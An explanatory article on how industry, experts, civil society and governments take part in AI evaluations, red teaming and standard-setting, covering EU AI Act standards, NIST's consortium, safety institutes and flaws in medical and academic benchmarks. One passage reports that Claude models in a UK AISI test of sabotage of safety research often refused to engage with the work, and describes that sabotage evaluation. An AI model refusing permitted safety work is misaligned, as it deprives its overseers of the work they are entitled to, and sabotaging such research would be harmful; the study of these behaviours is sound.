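# Involving industry, civil society and domain experts in AI safety testing and standard-setting: models and pitfalls

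## Who takes part in AI testing and standard-setting, and in what roles

AI safety testing means examining what an AI system can do and how it fails, before or after people start using it. Standard-setting means writing agreed documents on how organisations should build, test and manage these systems. Companies do much of both. Governments, specialists, campaign groups and, less often, people affected by AI systems also take part. The participants disagree about how much say each should have.

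In a hypothetical example, a company trains a general-purpose language model, and a hospital buys a chatbot that runs on it. Ward staff enter a drug and a patient's age, weight and diagnosis, and the chatbot recommends a dose. Several professions handle the recommendation before it reaches the patient, who never uses the software but can die if the dose is wrong.

### Evaluations, red teaming and standards

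An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it fails. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), sets out the steps. Evaluators decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and check that the questions measure it. They then fix the procedure (the questions, their wording and the scoring), try it on a small scale, run it in full and read through the records for errors. For the chatbot, evaluators might measure the share of recommended doses that a competent pharmacist would accept, using questions that describe a thousand made-up patients. Scoring open-ended answers requires a rubric, a grading scheme that states what an answer must contain to earn each mark. A second language model often does the marking, in which case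 the guide advises evaluators to compare its marks with human judgement on a sample. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, which allows testers to compare systems.

Red teaming is a looser form of testing in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly, so that its developer can find and fix the faults. A red teamer might pose as a doctor who insists that a senior colleague has approved a dose above the limit. The testers may be company staff, hired specialists or members of the public at an open event. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, the method's strength is that testers can adapt to the system they are testing. The report also warns that results depend on the team's members, instructions and number of rounds, and that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show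 that the risk is low.

Electropedia, an official vocabulary of technical terms, defines a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use (*standard*, 2013). A standard applies to many organisations and can specify which tests they run, whereas an evaluation yields a result about one system. Committees and consortia do much of the drafting and groundwork, including JTC 21, the joint European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, and the AI Consortium of NIST, the US standards institute.

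Neither a score nor a standard binds anyone by itself. Something else has to give it force:

- Law. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, an example that the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, discusses at some length. In the EU, standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request to give detail to a law. A firm that follows one, once the Commission has cited it, gains a presumption of conformity: authorities take the firm to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Firms may choose another route, but then they have to show compliance some other way.
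- Contract. The hospital can refuse to pay its supplier until the chatbot passes an agreed test.
- Purchasing rules. A health ministry can forbid all its hospitals to buy a chatbot that lacks a certain test result. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, observe that benchmark results already feed into procurement and oversight.
- Reputation. A poor place in a published ranking can cost a developer customers, and a company that signs a voluntary code risks embarrassment if it breaks its word.

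### The parties

Developers know how they trained a model and what safeguards they added, and they control access to the details. They want a product that works, sells and reaches the market before a rival's. They tend to lack impartiality about the test results and knowledge of the settings where people will use the product. According to an account of an October 2024 workshop published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

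Firms and public bodies that deploy AI know the setting where it will be used but may be unable to assess the model. A hospital, for example, knows its wards, record system and staff shortages, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model and may employ nobody who can test it. It wants to save time without taking on new liability.

Several kinds of outsider can make up for these gaps. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. They bring technical skill and sometimes early access to a model, and their governments want to know about serious dangers before the public is exposed to them. However, most test only by agreement with the developer, and few employ domain specialists such as hospital pharmacists. Private third-party evaluators can be independent of both the developer and its customers, though the International Network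 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects them to be short of money and computing power. Sector regulators, such as a medicines authority, have legal power to demand evidence and keep a product off the market, which the other testers usually lack. They want decisions that will stand up in court, but they depend heavily on what the applicant submits and may have few AI specialists.

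Domain experts are people with professional knowledge of a field in which AI is used or could do harm, such as physicians, virologists or, here, the hospital's pharmacist. They can recognise a wrong answer that looks right to an engineer. They want a tool that meets the norms of their profession, but they usually lack time and insight into how the system works. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, describes companies turning to such experts for problems that their own staff would struggle to identify. It lists unequal power and weak incentives among the obstacles to sustaining the collaboration.

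Civil society organisations, such as consumer, labour and human rights groups, see patterns across many individual complaints and want to protect the public. Tina Park of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and campaigners, argues that these groups have few clear ways to influence corporate decisions. In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI* (2025), she adds that some participants see their advice disappear and that some communities have given intellectual labour that others exploited. Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system, whether or not they use it. Patients, for example, know what happens after the dose leaves the ward. They want to get well and to have someone held responsible for mistakes, but they may not know that a chatbot was involved.

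In the hospital, five of these parties would probably catch different faults. The entries here are reasoned guesses about an invented case, not findings.

| Party | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The same question in other words gets a different dose; a persistent user can talk the chatbot past its limits | The ward's records hold some weights in pounds, and the chatbot reads them as kilograms |
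| Pharmacist | Doses too high for patients with failing kidneys; a dangerous combination with a drug the patient already takes | Errors that appear only after the developer updates the model |
| Regulator | The supplier tested on adults but sells to children's wards; nobody has planned a retest after updates | A shortcut that staff have invented and no document mentions |
| Nurse | The warning sits below the dose, off the bottom of the screen, and nobody scrolls down at three in the morning | A wrong dose that looks ordinary |
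| Patient group | Staff paste the chatbot's wording into discharge leaflets, and some families cannot follow it | An error in the underlying pharmacology |

### Where outsiders can enter

Outsiders can take part in an AI safety test at any of six stages: choosing which risks to test for, designing the test, running it, interpreting the results, setting the pass mark and deciding whether to release the system.

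The choice of risks limits what testing can find. If the hospital's test covers only the arithmetic of doses, it will not reveal that the leaflet is unreadable. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that matter for regulatory compliance or that have caused public controversy. For example, the audits under Local Law 144 covered race, ethnicity and sex but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that when campaigners asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure.

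In the design stage, designers turn a concern about an AI system into test questions and a scoring rule. Kenneth Holstein, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same workshop that organisers often leave domain experts out of this work, and that this leads to misleading evaluations. For example, a pharmacist who only marks answers once the test is running can identify a wrong dose, but cannot add questions about kidney patients if the designers forgot them.

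People can easily confuse interpreting test results with setting the pass mark. Suppose the chatbot gets 980 of 1,000 questions right, or 98 per cent, but all 20 errors fall among the 50 questions about patients with failing kidneys. Someone interpreting the results would notice that the chatbot is right only 60 per cent of the time for those patients. Deciding whether it should fail the test for that reason is a separate judgement about acceptable harm, which cannot be made from the data. Schwartz and colleagues point out that benchmarks inform minimum thresholds but rarely define what counts as adequate. The kind of error also matters. A chatbot that warns at the slightest doubt will catch nearly every dangerous dose but give nurses a great many false alarms. Warning less often would reduce the false alarms but let some dangerous doses through. Nurses, patients and the supplier might well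 disagree about the right balance.

Release is the decision to put the system into use or keep it in use. The developer decides whether to offer its model, and the hospital decides whether to switch on the chatbot. Companies and governments base these decisions partly on evaluations, but as of February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

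Companies mostly involve outsiders late in the development of AI systems. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent had involved end users and 23 per cent domain experts. Only 11 per cent had involved people who were affected by the system but did not use it, although 32 per cent said that such people existed. The corresponding figures for the general public were 4 and 28 per cent. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which take place after management has fixed the product's purpose. Most respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages are rough, but far fewer respondents had involved affected non-users than had recognised that they existed.

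Participation follows a different pattern in public-interest projects. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects with a documented mechanism for outsiders to influence decisions. Outsiders helped frame the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72, evaluation in 57 and model development in only 9 (a project can count at several stages). The catalogue shows that early involvement is feasible, but not how common it is, because it leaves out projects without such a mechanism and favours those with good websites in English or German.

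### Degrees of power

A group can take part in a stage without having power over it. The usual way of describing the difference comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts the ways federal programmes involved poor residents into eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation, because officials use the meetings to win support or to "cure" the residents. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. Residents can listen and speak, and under placation may sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Real power begins with partnership, in which residents negotiate with officials, and increases through delegated power to citizen control.

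For AI testing, it is usually enough to distinguish four degrees of participation. Patients are informed if a hospital puts up a notice about its chatbot. They are consulted if the hospital asks for their worries and then decides alone. They share the decision if their representatives vote on the pass mark, and they hold a veto if the chatbot cannot go live without their consent. NIST clearly used consultation for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a proposed method for building tailored AI assessments. It published a draft and gave anyone 60 days to comment, but NIST decides the final text. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which adapts the ladder of participation to AI, places many supposedly participatory projects, including user surveys and one-off consultations, on the tokenistic middle rungs.

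Involving outsiders earlier often doesn't give them more power. Kallina and colleagues found that when companies did bring outsiders in early, they only consulted small numbers of people in a few sessions. A patient group that lists its fears at a hospital's first planning meeting for a chatbot, and never hears back, has less power than a panel of nurses who see the chatbot a week before launch and can refuse it. But at that stage the nurses can only stop a bad design, not replace it with a better one.

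Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since neither officials nor residents form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. A low rung can also be useful, as when consultation changed a plan in Denver. Planners there assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

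People hold roughly six views on who should have which powers over AI tests and standards. Some would let industry lead. Others would rely on small groups of vetted specialists, or on sector regulators who test within their own fields. Advocates of broader participation want reserved seats for civil society, or a say in the decisions for the people affected. A sixth group cares most that evaluators be independent of the companies. These views overlap, and much of the disagreement is about whether different testers find different faults, whether companies gain more influence than others over the text of standards, and whether taking part changes decisions.

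## The case for letting industry lead

People who want industry to lead argue that companies understand the technology, because they build the models, hold the data and employ the engineers, and that they will have to apply whatever standard comes out. The European Commission made this case when replying to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained that a few large companies dominated the writing of standards for the AI Act. The Commission answered that translating law into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that the main users of the standards are private firms seeking legal certainty. "The role of the industry is therefore central in the standardisation process," it concluded.

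The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to adopt the rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission called those rules unsuitable because they would bar every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose "much needed technical industry expertise". On this view, writing a workable standard requires the people who might gain most from a lenient one.

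A committee with no software suppliers on it might set a rule that a hospital cannot follow in practice. Suppose it requires pharmacists to retest the hospital's dosing chatbot in full after every change. If the supplier makes small changes several times a week, the pharmacists cannot keep up. The hospital then has to ignore the rule or stop updating the software, which leaves known faults unfixed. A supplier's engineer would spot the problem at once and might propose a short automatic test for small changes and a full test for large ones. But the engineer's employer also pays for the retests, so if the engineer calls the rule unworkable, the committee has to work out whether it is impossible to follow or only expensive.

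In the United States, NIST treats private-sector leadership of standard-setting as normal. It refers to "the private sector-led standardization process" and prepares material for that process through a consortium of outside organisations. The European and American arrangements differ in where companies have influence and in what powers the government has over the result.

### How a European standard gains legal force

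Since 1985 the EU has confined many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. The first AI Act standard to complete the standard-setting process was EN 18286, on quality management.

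In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) explain in *Standard Setting* that officials refine a draft of such a request with the standards bodies and other interested groups. The standards bodies may refuse the request, though they usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. The Commission amended the 2023 request in 2025 to match the final text of the Act.

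ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was already available as a candidate for quality management. The Commission examined it but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed too much from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and companies, public authorities and campaign groups can nominate people by joining a national committee, usually for a fee. By September 2025 the participants came from organisations in more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the committee's secretariat. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who must keep working drafts confidential. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole,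 even if their employers want something else. The convenor of the working group responsible for EN 18286 comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms.

A draft leaves the working group when its experts approve it, unanimously if possible and otherwise by consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Under this definition, a lone objector cannot stop a draft, but a whole group of affected interests should be able to.

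The draft then goes to public enquiry, and national standards bodies collect comments. Anyone in a member country with a stake in the matter can comment without belonging to a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The comments go back to the working group. Pouget and colleagues write that countries often ask for opposite changes, and that the experts then look for a compromise or reject some requests, at the risk that a disappointed country will vote against the final text. A very hostile reception can lead to a rewrite and a second enquiry. The experts may also cut a disputed passage, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission asked for.

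National bodies vote at the enquiry and again on the final text, after which nobody may make technical changes. Each can approve, disapprove or abstain, and votes are weighted according to the country's population, as CEN/TC 278's *How we work*, a guide from another CEN committee, explains. When the Commission has requested the standard, the votes are counted twice, once for all members and once for those from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In CEN's table of results for enquiry ballots, a draft passes if the European Economic Area members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If only the full membership approves it, the result is "pending" and, under rules that CEN-CENELEC (2023) introduced that July, the committee has to take further action. Britain's standards body can therefore vote on an AI Act standard, but its vote cannot decide whether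 the standard passes. As a temporary measure to speed up the AI standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows JTC 21 to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Adoption has no legal effect under the AI Act until the Commission assesses the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. For AI, the Commission's own staff do this assessment instead of outside consultants. They use a checklist to check, among other things, whether the text fits EU law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests.

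The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. Providers that follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts their compliance has to disprove it.

The benefit covers only a supplier's management procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. If the hospital's chatbot counts as high-risk, a supplier that follows EN 18286 can presume that these procedures comply, but not that the doses are accurate enough or that nurses have enough control over the software.

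EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard with this status as of December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the other requested standards as still in development. It also says the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the one the hospital's chatbot runs on. Developers of those models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

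### What the Commission can refuse and what it cannot rewrite

In the same reply where it calls industry's role central, the Commission also describes its own role as "central" before, during and after drafting. It was responding to *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the making of harmonised standards in detail and check the final drafts.

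Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or draft standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI Act standard and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure, scope and fit with one another.

The Commission's strongest power is to decline to cite a finished standard that does not meet the requirements of the Act. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when the standards fall short. At the time of its reply, the Commission had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps that late standards would leave.

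However, the Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance" if the procedure was lawful and the text meets the Act's requirements. The committee, which includes firms, therefore decides whatever the law leaves open. Suppose a standard on accuracy let suppliers test dosing software on a general sample of patients, while Commission officials wanted a separate test for patients with failing kidneys. If the standard satisfied the Act without the extra test, the officials could argue for it at meetings but could not insert it.

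Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, see more room for the Commission to apply pressure than this formal division suggests. They identify several robust ways for it to influence standards bodies and their output, but warn that using them might damage the legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly. Firms would be reluctant to send their best engineers to a private committee whose texts officials routinely overruled.

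### The NIST AI Consortium

Companies and other organisations can use NIST's AI Consortium to work on tests and draft standards before a formal committee takes them up. NIST is not a regulator, and it has no equivalent of a citation in the EU's Official Journal, which gives a standard legal effect.

NIST announced the group as the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and its work began in January 2024. It had about 200 member organisations at launch, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and later grew to more than 280 by NIST's count. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST kept some of the consortium's earlier work but widened its aims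 to cover innovation, investment and adoption, including greater use of American AI technology. NIST expected activity to resume in earnest in August 2026.

Any organisation can apply to join NIST's AI Consortium if it is a legal entity and can contribute expertise, products, data or models. The *AI Consortium FAQs* encourage foreign organisations to apply but exclude individuals acting for themselves, so a patients' association with relevant expertise could join but an individual patient could not. NIST screens applicants and admits those with complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, which means it does not try to balance companies against other members.

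Members normally sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal agency. The agreement also limits what they may say in public about the consortium. It must name everyone who contributes on a member's behalf, including temporary helpers who never deal with NIST. A software company that wanted a nurse's help with consortium research would have to add the nurse to its agreement first.

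NIST has divided the work among six task groups:

- The zero draft group works on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It is to provide tools for deciding whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
- The annotation group supports a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA.
- The evaluation and measurement methods group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of AI testing, with input from several sectors.
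- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.
- The documentation cards group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, shares methods for measuring and evaluating AI in those fields.

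NIST defines zero drafts as "preliminary, stakeholder-driven drafts of standards that are as thorough as possible". The organisations in the task group help prepare the text, which then goes into the private standard-setting process as a proposal. A standards committee then follows its own procedures and can amend or abandon the text.

Even so, consortium members can greatly influence a standard through its zero draft, without having a vote on the final version. If the draft used the average score across all patients to assess dosing software, anyone who wanted a separate score for kidney patients would have to persuade the committee to add one. If the draft already included that score, a supplier who opposed it would have to argue for removing it.

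### Objections and replies

Rumman Chowdhury's complaint about companies that grade themselves also applies to standard-setting. A lenient test that one firm writes for itself misleads that firm's customers, while a lenient standard gives all its competitors the same easy test. In the EU, a lenient standard can also require the authorities to prove that a product that met it is unlawful.

The objection is most serious where the law calls for a judgement about acceptable harm. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk remaining after safety measures to be "judged to be acceptable". Pouget and colleagues point out that a standard could specify who must find the risk acceptable and whether the provider has to consult anyone. In food safety, experts can often set a number, such as a maximum lead content. Pouget and colleagues doubt that JTC 21 can do the same for AI, because the field is too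 varied and lacks decades of experience with established products. They expect standards to prescribe a process that relies on expert judgement instead. If the provider runs that process, it may end up deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can help show which errors a supplier can prevent and at what cost, but their knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many patients may receive a wrong dose.

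Supporters of the European system reply that industry cannot write whatever it likes, because other interests sit on the committee and drafts need consensus. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The strength of this reply depends partly on JTC 21's composition, which Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission dispute, and partly on how the committee handles disagreement. Sustained opposition from companies might keep out a strict clause, just as sustained opposition from consumer groups might keep out a bad one. Because experts can cut a passage that proves too controversial, consensus protects better against harmful additions than against omissions.

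Public enquiry lets outsiders notice what is missing, and it is a real check because national bodies can turn unanswered comments into votes against the draft. But the public sees the draft only once it is complete, after the working group has chosen its structure and main methods. Outsiders also cannot follow the discussions that led to those choices. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

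Official review has been more than a formality. The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard that many firms would presumably have liked to reuse, and its 2025 review found faults in the drafts while JTC 21 could still correct them. But officials check only whether a text satisfies the law, and a standard can do that without being the most protective one available. American zero drafts do not face this legal review, but they also bring no presumption of conformity.

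Critics can also point to delay. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the AI Act standards, in April 2025, and then a later one. EU legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028 instead of August 2026 and August 2027. A company that dislikes a rule can therefore benefit from a slow committee even if it loses every argument about the text. JTC 21's secretariat attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. If that is right, a committee of only experienced industry delegates might have finished sooner, and some of the delay is the result of letting more people in.

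The objection to the NIST consortium is different: its sponsor can change its purpose. Organisations that joined a safety consortium in 2024 had to sign an amendment accepting the wider aims to stay. FedScoop reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can hardly judge what was lost in the change. In NIST's defence, an elected government is entitled to set its agencies' priorities, some of the earlier work continues, and the task group on chemical and biological security is coming back. Private standards committees can also correct a zero draft that neglects safety, although it is harder for them to make up for drafts that NIST never commissions.

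The European Commission would find it harder to redirect JTC 21 in the same way. It can issue a new request, but CEN and CENELEC may refuse it, and national bodies vote on the resulting text. The rule that stops the Commission from strengthening a weak but lawful standard also stops a later Commission from rewriting a strict one.

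## The case for small groups of vetted specialists

Some tests require knowledge that few people have and that governments would rather not spread. To find out whether a model could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or hacking skills, evaluators must know which kinds of help would matter, and a detailed list of those would also help an attacker. Supporters of small specialist groups therefore want a few qualified people with deep access to the model to do the testing, instead of an open forum. Like advocates of industry leadership, they think participants should be chosen for their knowledge, but they look for much of that knowledge outside the companies, among government scientists, academics and contractors.

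*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four arrangements. A government institute can write a test alone, write it with contracted experts, pay outsiders to write it, or leave it to AI companies. The companies have the expertise and access, but they gain from a favourable result. Private evaluators may depend on the same companies for their next contract. Where both groups have such incentives and the possible harm is grave, the paper favours a bigger role for publicly accountable bodies. Classified data is another reason for a bigger public role, because private firms find it hard to work with on a large scale.

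The same memo qualifies this argument. Much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance, since a test can measure how well a model helps with harmless laboratory troubleshooting. Institutes that do everything themselves also spend a lot of money and don't add to the supply of evaluators outside government. If a danger is close and no test for it exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whoever can finish soonest develop one.

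### Government institutes, their network and the EU's panel

AI safety institutes come closest to this approach in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four advanced models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage, though the snapshot and another Claude model often refused to engage with the work. Members of the public could not have run this test because they had no access to the snapshot. But a developer that dislikes an institute's questions can usually stop offering such access.

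In November 2024, governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates the network in 2026. Only governments belong to it, but company leaders and civil society organisations joined the members at a meeting in Seoul that year.

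The EU also has a panel of individual experts. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission appointed 60 people to a Scientific Panel for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It also appointed a separate Advisory Forum, with seats for civil society and business. The panel's members have experience in advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. They advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, evaluation methods, the legal classification of models, and risks large enough to affect the whole EU.

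Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the Commission selects the panel's experts for their scientific or technical knowledge, and they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, must keep what they learn confidential and must publicly declare their interests. The Commission had rejected conflict-of-interest rules for JTC 21 because they would have shut out industry's engineers. Strict rules are presumably workable for the panel because it advises on enforcement and does not have to write specifications that firms can follow.

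### How expert knowledge becomes a test

Institutes rarely publish their most sensitive tests, so a medical benchmark shows the process better. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to measure how well language models handle conversations about health.

*Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), an independent analysis, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part in creating HealthBench. That is a broad group by the standards of the field, but the test still has gaps. Of its 5,000 conversations, 85 per cent are in English. Only 1,030 mention the patient's age, and 14 per cent of those concern people over 65, who are the most likely to take several drugs at once.

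Each test conversation ends with a message the model must answer. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and Liu and Liu warn that invented patients may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of subject of real ones. The physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, about ten per conversation. According to the news site TechRound, a response earns up to ten points for meeting a criterion, or loses points if the criterion describes something harmful.

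Suppose a nurse asks what dose to give a patient with failing kidneys. The criteria might give ten points for a safe dose, seven for asking about the latest kidney test and three for saying when to repeat the test, and deduct eight for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer that gives a safe dose and says when to repeat the test earns 13 of 20 points, or 0.65. If it also recommends the dangerous combination, it earns 5, or 0.25. Whoever chose the eight-point penalty made a judgement about harm as well as medicine, and a different physician might have given that answer zero.

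Designers then check whether the experts agree. For part of HealthBench, two or sometimes more physicians independently judged whether the same answer met the same criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent. Chance could account for much of the agreement in the other 77.5 per cent, because the physicians passed 77 per cent of answers overall, and two people who each passed that share at random would agree about 65 per cent of the time.

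Better recruitment would apparently not have reduced disagreement much. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians did not agree more within their own specialty, although the analysis had to infer specialties from the cases they graded and could have missed an effect. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context in a question more than doubled the odds of a split, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Designers can supply missing context, but it explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

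To set a human baseline for the models' scores, physicians answer the same questions and are graded by the same criteria. OpenAI reported that its latest models beat the doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The result applies only to written replies to chat messages. Doctors at work can also examine the patient, ask follow-up questions and look up the record, which this kind of baseline doesn't measure.

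OpenAI scored the answers with one of its own language models, GPT-4.1, because physicians could not mark every answer from every new model. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement between the grader and the physicians ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, as did agreement among the physicians. The grader therefore performs about as well as a second doctor, and both do poorly on borderline cases.

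OpenAI later built HealthBench Professional for clinicians' own work, with 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. The tasks come from real use, which answers part of Liu and Liu's criticism. *MDIA* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system on the new benchmark, points out a conflict of interest when a benchmark's maker also sells models. Such a conflict is harder to spot if a company has not disclosed that it paid for a test. The paper also treats the scores as technical evidence that cannot replace trials led by clinicians. A hospital could use HealthBench to rule out poor chatbots, but it would still have to test the others on its own wards.

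### Where expert-written tests go wrong

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that developers often use to show how much their models know. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize fund. Software first put each question to several leading models and rejected any they could answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this test and went to reviewers with graduate degrees.

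FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI research tools, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the scientific literature. It found that about 29 per cent had wrong or misleading answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element that is probably a solid, and scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it. The exam's organisers ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and put the error rate at about 18 per cent. The rate rose to 25 per cent if they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, so part of the gap comes from the rule for settling disagreements.

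The screening step probably made the problem worse. It kept the questions that models failed, and a model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer, and that models solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The screen removes 76 sound questions and keeps the other 19 along with all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to 21 per cent. Reviewers could have caught the faulty questions, but the organisers did not require a full check of the reasoning if it would take more than five minutes.

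Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam for Alibaba, which also develops models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The roughly three quarters that did not pass unchanged are not all faulty, because the reviewers set a strict standard and counted questions in subjects without clear right answers as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

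Both sides can use this case. Supporters of small groups can blame the errors on a large, loosely supervised pool of contributors competing for prizes, and can point out that Zhai and colleagues fixed questions by having two expert teams work independently and a third group decide. Opponents can answer that outsiders found the errors only because the questions were public. If a secret test of biological misuse had the same error rate, only the few people allowed to see it could find the errors.

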